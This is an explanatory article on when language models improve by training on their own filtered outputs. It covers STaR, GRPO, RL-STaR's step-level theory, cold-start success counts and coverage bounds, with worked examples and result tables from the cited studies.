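# Competence thresholds for self-improvement through self-generated training data

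## Training a model on its own output

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and writes by drawing from those probabilities one token at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of mostly human text. Many then add a stage in which the model generates its own training data. The model attempts problems, some procedure selects some of the attempts, and training makes text like the selected attempts more probable. The updated model then attempts problems again. Developers do this partly to avoid the cost of having people write out solutions, and partly so that human solutions no longer limit what the model can learn.

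The best-known case is from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a loop of this kind, without human-written solutions, that raised a model's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The paper also reports that the company's early experiments with two smaller models failed. Whether the loop produces any gain seems to depend on something about the base model (the model as it stands before the loop starts). A loop's competence threshold is the lowest ability at which its base model improves on a given budget.

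### One round of the loop

Suppose a developer has 1,000 maths problems and a model that gets 20% of its attempts right on average. The model writes eight attempts at each problem. Because it samples its tokens at random, the attempts differ, sometimes in method and sometimes only in where they make an arithmetic error. A checker, in the simplest case a program that compares each final answer with a list of correct ones, accepts about 1,600 of the 8,000 attempts. Easy problems supply seven or eight correct attempts each, while several hundred hard ones may supply none.

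Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the 1,600 kept attempts more likely. Round two starts from the adjusted model. If its success rate is now 26%, about 2,080 attempts pass, ideally including some on problems where all eight earlier attempts failed.

DeepSeek's rounds were about this size, but there were 650 of them. In each round, the model wrote 8,192 attempts, 16 per problem, and trained on them once, in 16 steps of 512 attempts each. The whole run took 10,400 steps.

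*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides a round into generating, verifying and updating, and sets a condition for each. The attempts must vary in quality, because a model that always writes its single most likely answer gives the checker nothing to choose between. The checker's verdicts must carry information about which attempts are better. The updated model must reproduce the quality of the selected set. The gain in a round is then at least the rise in accuracy from filtering, minus the loss when training copies the filtered set. The paper reports that this loss is often small, so the gain depends mostly on the attempts and the checker.

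### What happens without selection

If the developer skips the checker and trains on everything, the model should in theory not change on average. Take a model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. When the sample is A, training pushes the model towards A in proportion to 0.3, the probability A still lacks. When the sample is B, training pushes it away from A in proportion to 0.7. The average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) gives the general form of this argument and tests it. Over five rounds, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely moved, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it became more confident. The randomness in its answers fell by 60% over four rounds, and accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 80.0% among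 the fifth of test items on which it was most confident. The paper traces the drift to two common shortcuts, training twice on each answer and excluding the least likely tokens when sampling. With both removed, the randomness stayed flat, though the researchers ran that version only once.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define *sharpening* as any process that shifts a model's probability towards the responses its own scoring rates highest, and they note that it cannot create information the model lacks. Sharpening can still raise accuracy if the highest-rated responses are right more often than the others, because the model then gives in one attempt an answer it would otherwise have reached only by sampling many times and choosing the best-scoring one. If the highest-rated responses are no more accurate, sharpening only makes the model more confident.

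*Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, an early and small model, consistently fell into repeating itself after extended training on its own unselected text. But steady drift in one direction seems uncommon. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as superstitious optimism in models and trained each generation on the output of the last. In the trials with free-form documents, the trait grew markedly in 12 of 270. It grew reliably only when they kept training the same model to prefer its recent outputs to the original model's, which is a form of selection.

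### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

There are two common ways to train on the selection. *Fine-tuning on kept attempts* discards the rejected attempts and trains the model to imitate the rest token by token, like any other training text. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this step cannot lower the success rate if the imitation is exact and the kept attempts are true successes. Under these conditions, it fails only by leaving the model almost unchanged. Neither condition holds perfectly in a real loop, and an unreliable checker can keep many wrong attempts.

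*Reinforcement learning* also uses the rejected attempts. The version most relevant here is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the checker gives each attempt a reward. An attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, while limiting how much one step can change the model.

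If the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, a group of 16 with four correct attempts has an average reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With only one correct attempt in the group, that attempt scores +3.87 and the other fifteen −0.26 each. Rare successes are therefore strongly reinforced, which is a large part of why these loops can start from low success rates. If all 16 attempts are wrong, or all 16 are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *RePO* (2025) states that GRPO loses its signal on problems that are too hard or too easy.

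DeepSeekMath compared GRPO with fine-tuning on kept attempts, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and GRPO did better. But the fine-tuned model learned from a right-or-wrong rule, while GRPO learned from the graded scores of a separate reward model, so the result does not isolate the value of penalising wrong attempts. The same experiments showed more clearly that fine-tuning did much better when the attempts came from the current model than when they all came from the starting model.

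### Where the signal comes from

Both ways of training depend on something to say which attempts are good. Loops differ most in what that is:

- An answer key, which settles the matter wherever a problem has one short, known answer.
- An automatic checker that can err, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Tests can pass a program with a bug they do not exercise.
- The model's own grading, where the model reads its attempts and marks them.
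- A vote, where the answer that occurs most often among the attempts counts as right.
- The result of a game, often against a copy of the same model, where the rules decide who won.

The more a training loop relies on the model for its signal, the more the quality of that signal depends on how good the model already is. Games are an exception, because the rules stay correct however badly both sides play.

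Russo gives a calculation showing that imitating successes can help even when the signal is very weak. Two options are chosen equally often and succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes changes how often they are chosen to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. The same calculation applies if the options are wrong and correct attempts and success means acceptance by a checker. The checker then accepts correct attempts one percentage point more often than wrong ones (a difference called Youden's index), and one full round of exact imitation raises the share of correct attempts from 50% to 50.5%.

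### From one round's accuracy to the next

A loop can be described by a function F that takes the model's accuracy *a* before a round and returns its accuracy after it. Running the loop means applying F repeatedly. A *fixed point* is an accuracy that F leaves unchanged, so F(a) = a. If the slope of F there is between 0 and 1, a model that starts slightly above or below the fixed point gets closer to it each round, and the loop settles. If the slope is greater than 1, the model moves farther away each round. The fixed point is then a *tipping point*, above which the loop raises accuracy and below which it lowers accuracy.

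An invented map shows both kinds. Let F(a) = a + 2a(a − 0.3)(0.8 − a). It has fixed points at 0, 30% and 80%, and the one at 30% is a tipping point, with a slope of 1.3. Three models that start close together end up far apart:

| Start | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21.9% | 17.5% | 11.8% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 35% | 38.7% | 45.1% | 55.8% | 69.9% | 78.6% |

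Real loops don't necessarily have a tipping point. Where one exists, its position depends on the checker, and in the simplest case, a majority vote, it is at one half. The map still helps distinguish four outcomes that people often confuse.

*Stalling* means that the loop yields no usable signal and the model does not improve. On the map, F(a) equals or nearly equals a across a range of low accuracies. A group of attempts gives no usable signal when all of them are wrong. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) notes that the same happens when the attempts are nearly identical. A stalled loop may start to work if the model makes more attempts, because one of them may be the first success.

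A model gets worse when F(a) is below a. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) describes the usual mechanism, which it calls "error avalanching". The model trains on its own unchecked mistakes, makes more of them, and its performance degrades severely within a few rounds. A bigger budget doesn't help in this case, because more rounds only make the model worse.

Self-training loops that work usually improve the model up to a plateau. In *I2D2* (2022), a model wrote short statements, a separately trained critic filtered out the invalid ones, and the model trained on the rest. The share of valid statements before filtering rose from 45% to 58%, then to 62%. If gains kept shrinking in the same proportion, from 13 points to 4 and so on, the share would settle near 64%. Two gains are far too few to establish that limit, but shrinking gains are typical. Song and colleagues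 likewise found that the benefit of self-grading faded almost to nothing within two or three rounds.

*Self-amplifying* improvement also requires the gain from each round to make the next round's gain larger. In the invented map, the model that starts at 35% gains 1.6 points, then 2.1, then 2.8. Its gains keep growing until it passes 60%, then shrink as it approaches the plateau. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, self-amplification on a fixed set of problems must eventually end. I2D2's loop improved in every round but was not self-amplifying. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) assumes that the gap between a model's ability to check and its ability to solve drives the gains, and that both abilities rise as the loop runs. Under these assumptions, gains shrink to a plateau if solving improves faster than checking,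 and would grow only if checking improved faster.

The accuracy map omits some properties that affect later rounds, so two models with the same accuracy can develop differently, for instance if one still produces varied attempts and the other gives the same wrong answer every time. Song and colleagues found that variety shrank while accuracy rose. After several rounds, fewer problems had even one correct answer among a large number of attempts. The loop that Sumit and colleagues ran would look like a fixed point on the map, although the model kept changing.

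### Why the starting level matters

Researchers usually test a training method on small models, which are cheap, before deciding whether to spend more. This works as long as the method behaves the same way at both scales. DeepSeek-R1 reports that reinforcement learning from scratch first produced no meaningful improvement on AIME with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Gains appeared with models of 32 billion parameters and more. The paper recommends testing the method only on sufficiently large models.

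Size is probably a stand-in for something else, though, and a model's existing ability on the training problems looks like a better candidate for the threshold. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, against 7.9% for the conventionally trained version of that model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, lists successes with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest of those models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's own solutions, so it was small but already had some skill.

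*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows that a trial on a small model can make self-training look ineffective even when it works on larger ones. The paper tested a training loop without an answer key on logic puzzles, using three sizes of model from one family. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 31% relative to its starting accuracy, and the 12-billion-parameter model came close to a 27-billion-parameter model that had not gone through the loop. The paper suggests that the loop needs a base accuracy of roughly 30%, but with only three sizes tested, that figure is more an interpretation of the pattern than a measurement.

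Short trials have a similar weakness. In the hypothetical map above, one round lowers the 25% model's accuracy by 1.4 points and raises the 35% model's by 1.6. A test of 500 problems has a sampling error of about two points at these accuracies, so a researcher who ran only one round could easily miss that the first model was heading for zero and the second for 80%.

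## Keeping only the solutions that reach a known answer

Checking solutions against an answer key removes every wrong final answer, but it doesn't check the reasoning, and the model trains on the whole solution. The quality of the training data therefore depends heavily on how often the base model reaches correct answers through sound reasoning.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, set out an early loop of this kind that many later methods extend. The name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner. The loop needs a pretrained model, a set of problems with known answers, and about ten worked examples. One round has four steps:

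1. The model reads the worked examples and then a problem, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. It makes one attempt per problem, at a low sampling temperature, so the attempt stays close to the model's most probable text.
2. A program compares the answer with the key and keeps the attempt if they match.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. Zelikman and colleagues call this *rationalization*. If the new attempt ends in the right answer, it joins the training data without the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided.
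4. Fine-tuning on the kept attempts produces the model for the next round.

Each round fine-tunes the original pretrained model, to limit overfitting, so only the better set of attempts carries over to the next round. The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Without the hints, this happens once the model stops solving new training problems, because failed problems add nothing to the training data.

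### What the loop did for GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues first trained GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, to add two numbers of one to five digits by writing out the sum and carry for each column. Before training, GPT-J got under 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% right overall, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on 10,000 sums without the written steps. Without rationalization, the model stayed poor at sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

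The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight calculations.

| GPT-J, accuracy on held-out questions | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, answer only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Worked examples, reasoning first | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
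| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J came within half a point of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times its size. The relative gain on GSM8K is large but harder to interpret. By the end, the loop without rationalization kept attempts at 25% of the training problems, but the model solved only 10.1% of the test problems. Some of the late training successes probably came from recalling problems the model had already trained on.

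### Starting above chance

Zelikman and colleagues say that the first round of their method works only if the model's accuracy with a few worked examples is above chance. They report that GPT-2 could not get started even in arithmetic, but they give no figures.

Random guessing is right 20% of the time on a question with five options, but almost never when the model must produce a number itself. This is why GPT-J could start from 3.1% on GSM8K, a score that would be far below chance on a yes/no task, and still more than triple it.

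Zelikman and colleagues add that filtering by answer lets through a lot of poor reasoning on tasks where chance accuracy is high. If a model either reasons its way to the right answer or picks an option at random, GPT-J's 36.6% on five-option questions consists of about 21 points of real solutions and 16 points of lucky guesses, so 43% of the kept attempts contain worthless reasoning. With the same ability on yes/no questions, GPT-J would score 60%, and about two thirds of the kept attempts would be guesses. If every answer were a three-digit number, guesses would make up less than 1%. An answer key is therefore a fallible check on reasoning, with a Youden's index of 0.8 on five options and 0.5 on two.

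Sampling more varied attempts does not necessarily help a weak model. Zelikman and colleagues tried higher sampling temperatures instead of hints, hoping to collect more successes, but got more right answers with wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written steps became nonsense and the model stopped improving. DeepSeek's loop worked with many varied attempts per problem, but its base model was far stronger. The two set-ups differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, though the contrast fits the idea that extra sampling helps once the model reaches right answers more often by sound reasoning than by luck.

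### A condition on every step

In *RL-STaR*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) define "above chance" precisely enough to prove results about it. They treat a solution as a fixed number of steps, N. At each step the model sees only the current line and picks one of M possible next lines, only one of which is correct. Its skill at a step is a number δ, and it picks the correct line with probability (1 + (M − 1)δ)/M. It therefore picks at random when δ = 0 and almost always picks correctly as δ approaches 1. The wrong lines are all equally likely. The loop keeps every attempt that ends in the right answer, and training reproduces the frequencies in the kept attempts exactly. They leave out rationalization.

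Take two steps with two options each, and a model that gets each step right 60% of the time (δ = 0.2). It reaches the right answer if both steps are right, which happens 36% of the time, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel, which happens 16% of the time. Its success rate is 52%. Among the kept attempts, 36 in every 52 have a correct first step, so after training the model gets that step right 69% of the time. Repeating the calculation gives:

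| Rounds completed | Success rate | Kept attempts with wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 30.8% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 99.7% | under 0.01% |

Wrong steps pass the filter in every round, but they lead to the right answer less often than correct steps do, so they become rarer with each round. The gains build on themselves until the success rate nears its ceiling.

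Chang and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of steps and options if the model starts above chance at every step, or at all but one. The success rate then never falls between rounds, the skill at every step approaches 1, and wrong steps vanish from the training data in the limit. If two or more steps start at chance, nothing changes.

The exception for a single step makes the condition slightly weaker than Zelikman and colleagues' rule. Suppose the model guesses the first of the two steps and gets the second right 60% of the time. Its final answers are right half the time, which is chance, but 30% of its attempts reach the right answer through a correct first step and only 20% through a wrong one. After one round, it gets the first step right 60% of the time, so the loop has started to improve the model. If the model guesses both steps, right answers come equally often from correct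 and wrong first steps, so filtering by the answer doesn't favor correct first steps.

The update formula also gives the speed of improvement. Write 1 − δ for the shortfall at a step. Then

new shortfall = old shortfall × (1 − product of δ at the other steps) ÷ (success rate ÷ chance),

where chance is 1/M. A model at twice the chance level at least halves its shortfall at every step in one round.

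A model barely above chance can therefore improve very quickly or hardly at all, depending on the number of steps. With three steps, 64 options and δ = 0.1 at every step, the model gets each step right 11% of the time and the final answer right 1.66% of the time, against 1.56% for guessing. The formula predicts that final-answer accuracy will rise to 2.0%, 6.0% and 63% over the next three rounds. With ten steps and the same δ, the model still satisfies the condition, but each round reduces the shortfall by less than one part in a hundred million. No real run could detect that improvement or build on it. Chang and colleagues assume enough attempts to measure every frequency exactly. With a finite number of attempts, the threshold for long solutions is much higher than their condition implies.

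They also ran the loop on real models, including GPT-2. They reset each model's weights and pretrained it on deliberately noisy solutions to control its starting skill. The tasks were short, such as converting a number to binary. GPT-2 reached a nearly perfect success rate even when it started at chance on the first step and at δ = 0.2 on the others. So GPT-2's lack of arithmetic skill, not an inability to learn from such a loop, probably held back Zelikman and colleagues. These tests were easier for GPT-2, though, because it could choose only among valid next lines.

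As the theorem predicts, GPT-2 did not reach a near-perfect success rate when two steps started at chance. But it did improve somewhat, which the theorem rules out. This happened because training gave extra weight to whatever was most common in the kept attempts, instead of copying their frequencies exactly, so the steps that began above chance kept getting better.

### When wrong reasoning reaches the right answer

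Other assumptions make the theory too optimistic. Chang and colleagues assume that no step starts below chance, but a real model can prefer a particular wrong step, perhaps because of a common misconception. Their two-step formula shows what could happen if the model gets each step right only 40% of the time, a value they exclude. Both steps are right in 16% of attempts, and two errors cancel in 36%. The success rate is again 52%, and it rises through the same values to 99.7%. But this time the loop removes the correct steps, so the model ends up with almost perfect answers and almost entirely wrong reasoning. In this example, δ = 0 is a tipping point for the reasoning but not for the success rate, which rises on both sides of it.

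The assumption that the model sees only the current line matters even more. Language models normally see the whole text, including the original question. Chang and colleagues rework the two-step example so that the second step depends on both the question and the first step. After one round, the model has learned which answer goes with which question, regardless of what it wrote in between. Every attempt then passes the filter, so the training data stops changing. With 60% skill at each step, 30.8% of the kept attempts permanently contain wrong reasoning.

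Chang and colleagues reply that real solutions mostly break down into small steps that depend on recent text, so models nearly satisfy the assumption in practice. This seems reasonable for long calculations, where a wrong carry usually spoils the sum. It is less convincing for multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess the answer from the question alone even if its reasoning is faulty. The attempts that Zelikman and colleagues published include several examples of this. In one, the model was asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran home. It noted that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree.

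Some evidence suggests that STaR improved the reasoning as well as the answers. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training, and had 20 crowdworkers each rank the explanations for ten of them. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the earlier one. The test was small, and people may prefer an explanation that is incorrect.

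### How hints lower the threshold

Rationalization gives the base model the answer as a hint, so the model only has to write a derivation that leads to that answer, whereas without hints it must solve a problem to learn anything from it.

Hints made a large difference in arithmetic. Each round used 10,000 sums spread evenly over five lengths, so about 2,000 had two digits. Without hints, GPT-J's success rate of below 1% would have produced fewer than 20 correct two-digit attempts in the first round. With hints, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose to 32% after one round, and it then learned several lengths at once.

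The hints did almost nothing on GSM8K, where they supplied attempts for only 0.5% of the training problems. This is probably because the digits of a sum reveal much of each written step, whereas the final number in a word problem reveals little about the calculations behind it. Rationalization therefore lowers the threshold only where the model can already reason backwards from the answer.

Hints also weaken the filter, because a model that can copy the answer from the prompt may reach it without good reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, many of the hinted attempts only asserted that the correct option had the required property. When the training data included hinted examples, the model sometimes learned to copy the answer outright. In one case it argued that a man waiting for his wife would be at an airport, because people wait for flights there, and then gave the hinted answer, "train station".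 Hints still raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 3.7 points, so the benefit of the extra problems apparently outweighed the harm from the poor reasoning.

### What later work has added

Most later methods still check attempts against known answers but make more use of the attempts. V-STaR, from 2024, also keeps the wrong attempts and trains a separate model on both right and wrong ones to judge new solutions.

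Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, reran plain STaR on newer models for three rounds, using MATH, a set of competition problems. Three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters started between 3% and 13% and moved by less than 0.2 points. The Qwen-3 models started much higher:

| Qwen-3 model | Before STaR | After STaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 41.44% | 38.16% |
| 4 billion | 40.66% | 43.20% |
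| 8 billion | 45.86% | 49.52% |

The smallest Qwen-3 model started slightly ahead of the 4-billion-parameter model and still got worse, which suggests that the threshold isn't simply a level of accuracy. Yeom and colleagues' own method also trains the model to label its attempts as right or wrong. With this extra training, the smallest model finished at 42.34%, but it made almost no difference for the largest model (49.76%).

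Russo's theorem rules out exact imitation as the cause of this drop, even if some successes were lucky. The cause must be something the theorem leaves out, such as too few attempts, imperfect training or a difference between training and test problems.

By the same analysis, a low success rate is not an obstacle in itself. At a single decision, the relative gain from one round equals the variance of the success probability across the model's options, divided by the square of its mean. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two approaches, one that works 2% of the time and one that never works. Imitating its successes makes it always choose the first approach, which raises its success rate from 1% to 2%. If both approaches work 1% of the time, imitation changes nothing. A loop with an answer key therefore needs some of the model's approaches to succeed more often than others, and enough attempts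 to produce some successes.

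## How many successes a training run needs before it takes off

A model that never reaches a right answer gains nothing from even a perfect answer key. Researchers call this the *cold-start problem*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training runs, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the base model. The software had no bug, but every attempt in every group failed, so there was nothing to reinforce.

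A weak model may have a low but nonzero success rate, such as one correct answer in a few hundred or a few thousand attempts. Whether training takes off then depends on how many attempts the model makes and how the developer groups them.

### The chance that a group holds a success

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. All N attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so the group holds at least one success with probability

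1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, a group of N attempts has a 1 − (1 − q)^N chance of containing at least one success. Adding up this chance over every group in a run gives the expected number of groups with a success. When q is much smaller than 1/N, the chance is close to N × q, so a model with a success rate of 0.1% gets a success in about 1.6% of its groups of 16. The chance levels off at higher success rates. At 20%, about 97% of groups of 16 already contain a success, and making the groups four times as large raises that by less than 3 percentage points.

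The average success rate over all problems can be misleading. Suppose two models are each right 10% of the time. The first has a 10% chance on every problem, so 81% of its groups of 16 attempts at a problem include at least one success. The second always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. It learns nothing because the attempts in each group are either all right or all wrong.

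### A world where the count is known

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues tested whether a count of successes predicts which training runs work. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. In each game, obstacles such as a locked chest block the way out of a room. Two tools lie beside each obstacle, for example a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. Under the rules in the main experiment, the lock has changed in 5% of cases, and then only the hammer works.

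When the key fails, the player sees the same message whether or not the lock has changed, and so has to infer which is true. The chance that the lock has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The hammer is the better choice once that chance passes 44%, so a good player switches to it after two failures.

The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch after two failures, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000. They then ran a simple form of GRPO, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a few moves. A standard run had 200 steps of 512 attempts, or 102,400 attempts. They counted a run as having taken off if the model became clearly more likely to make the switch on more than half of nine test rules, which each pair an obstacle with its usual tool.

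Of 210 runs, 138 did not learn to switch tools after failures for any of the nine rules, 53 learned to do so for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. The models that succeeded seem to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

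When the games had shown the switch in at most 1 in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs took off. Training kept rewarding the key because it usually works, and the small probability these models had given the hammer fell by a quarter to a half. A rare behaviour can therefore become rarer if a more common one also earns rewards.

The count that separated the two kinds of run was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches to the hammer and wins. Groups in which only the key wins do not count, since they reinforce the key. The researchers computed this number from the base model before training. Across 400 runs, half took off when the expected number was about 35, one in ten at about 10, and nine in ten at about 80. Their fitted curve, with D as the expected number of successful groups, is

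chance of take-off = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D)),

which is roughly 1 − exp(−(D/45)^1.5). The exponent of 1.5 is informative. If each successful group had the same independent chance of starting the take-off, the exponent would be 1, and it would take 22 times as many groups to go from one run in ten to nine in ten. The observed factor is eight, which suggests that successes build on each other.

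### An illustration

Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts in groups of 16, which gives 6,400 groups, and that every problem has the same success rate. The fitted curve then gives:

| Success rate of the rare behaviour | Expected successful groups | Chance of take-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.035% | 36 | 50% |
| 0.08% | 81 | 91% |

Raising the model's success rate from 0.01% to 0.08% moves the run from probable failure to probable success, but ordinary testing would hardly reveal the difference. In 1,000 attempts, a model at 0.01% would have a 90% chance of no successes, and a model at 0.08% would have a 45% chance. In about 10,000 attempts, a tenth of the run's budget, the first model would average one success and the second eight.

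The experimenters avoided this difficulty by computing the exact probability the model gave to each possible action, which is feasible in a game with few valid moves. A developer working with free-form solutions would have to estimate the success rate by sampling.

### Group size, repeats and restarts

For a fixed number of attempts, larger groups mean fewer groups. This mattered a great deal in the puzzle world because models could learn the switch only from problems with a changed lock, about one in 20. The third column below follows from that proportion, and the last column gives results for the models that had seen the switch most often.

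| Attempts per group | Groups in the run | Groups with a changed lock (about) | Runs that took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 320 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 1 of 10 |

With groups of 256, the expected number of successful groups per run was at most about 20, no matter how often the model tried the hammer. The total number of successful attempts was about the same as with groups of four, but a second success in a group adds little to the first.

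Showing the same problem again creates a new group and another chance of success. When the researchers presented the 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs took off. Repeats helped more than the extra groups alone would explain, since the model's chance of success on a problem grows as it practises. In another test, with the number of groups held constant, 6 of 10 runs took off when the model saw each problem once, and all 10 did when it saw each problem 32 times.

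A larger budget also helped runs take off. With the switch in one of 232 training decisions, no run took off on the standard budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times that budget. The curve had predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, half of the runs should take off at about 40 times the standard budget, though nobody has tested this.

Starting over from the base model wastes any progress a run has made. The researchers split a fixed budget into one, two, four or eight separate runs, and the number of seeds (out of ten) with at least one take-off fell from 9 to 7, 5 and 3. When they instead continued training from runs that had failed to take off, 21 of 30 took off.

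Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated seven of their tests under twelve changes to the training recipe, 910 runs in all. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of successful attempts or of distinct problems solved. But the threshold of 35 successful groups changed with the recipe. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer made a run need two to three times as many. Dividing scores by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, raised the requirement by about half, although it gives a lone success a much higher score.

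Model size, from 1.3 to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence about commercial models, which are thousands of times larger. The researchers also note that the world is synthetic, that they studied only one kind of behaviour and one family of algorithms, and that their fit across recipes failed to predict recipes outside the range it covered. They could not run the training on a public model with 7 billion parameters because it won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it replied with invalid actions.

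### Coverage: a lower limit on the cost of searching

Theoretical work reaches a related conclusion without simulating any runs. *Coverage* is how much probability a base model already gives to good answers. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines a coverage coefficient by comparing the base model with an ideal trained model, the one that best balances reward against staying close to the base model. For each answer to each problem, the probability under the ideal model is divided by the probability under the base model, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If the ideal model almost always writes a certain correct answer and the base model writes it once in 2,000 attempts, the coefficient is at least about 2,000.

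They prove that any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model must draw a number of samples at least on the order of

min(coverage coefficient, exp(R/β)),

where R is the maximum reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model. The second term matters when the penalty is strong, because the ideal model then can't be far from the base model and there is less to find.

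Poor coverage does not necessarily increase the number of verdicts needed from the checker. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative answers can learn from far fewer verdicts, but it still has to do the computation to find those answers. Needing fewer verdicts matters when they are expensive, as when a person grades each attempt. Checking against an answer key takes almost no computation, so most of the computation goes to sampling, and coverage determines how much is needed.

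The bound and the puzzle experiment are reasonably consistent. In the illustration above, a success rate of 0.035% corresponds to a coefficient of about 2,900, which is roughly the number of attempts needed to see a first success. A run needed 102,400 attempts for even odds of taking off, or about 36 successes.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a finer measure called the *coverage profile*. For a number N, it is the share of good answers that the base model produces at least N times less often than a reference model. If each problem has one correct answer and the reference model always gives it, this is the share of problems on which the base model's success rate is 1/N or lower. They prove that the profile determines how well a model does when it makes about N attempts and a checker picks the best.

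Their experiments on a graph-reasoning task also show why next-token prediction, the usual measure of pretraining, can be a poor guide to the threshold. As training continued, prediction kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse, so two base models with similar prediction scores could need very different budgets. Chen and colleagues write that some form of coverage is also thought necessary for reinforcement learning methods like GRPO, but that this is less well understood.

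One reason for caution is that problems share skills. The puzzle model learned to switch to the alternative on a rule where it had never tried it. It had no successes on that rule, but its successes on other rules apparently covered the shared skill well enough.

### Small models with answer keys

Small models may not lie below the threshold, despite the failures DeepSeek reported with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports GRPO runs on ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and every model improved. The runs used about 8,000 school and competition problems, with eight attempts per problem and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The table lists eight of the models by their starting score on 500 problems from MATH. The AIME scores are averages over 32 attempts.

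| Base model | Parameters | MATH before | MATH after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.1 | 7 billion | 4.2% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 13.6% | 23.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 15.8% | 34.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 7 billion | 19.4% | 39.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 59.0% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
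| Mistral-Small | 24 billion | 43.6% | 70.6% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 64.6% | 78.2% | 0.3% | 15.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32 billion | 68.6% | 82.4% | 4.5% | 27.2% |

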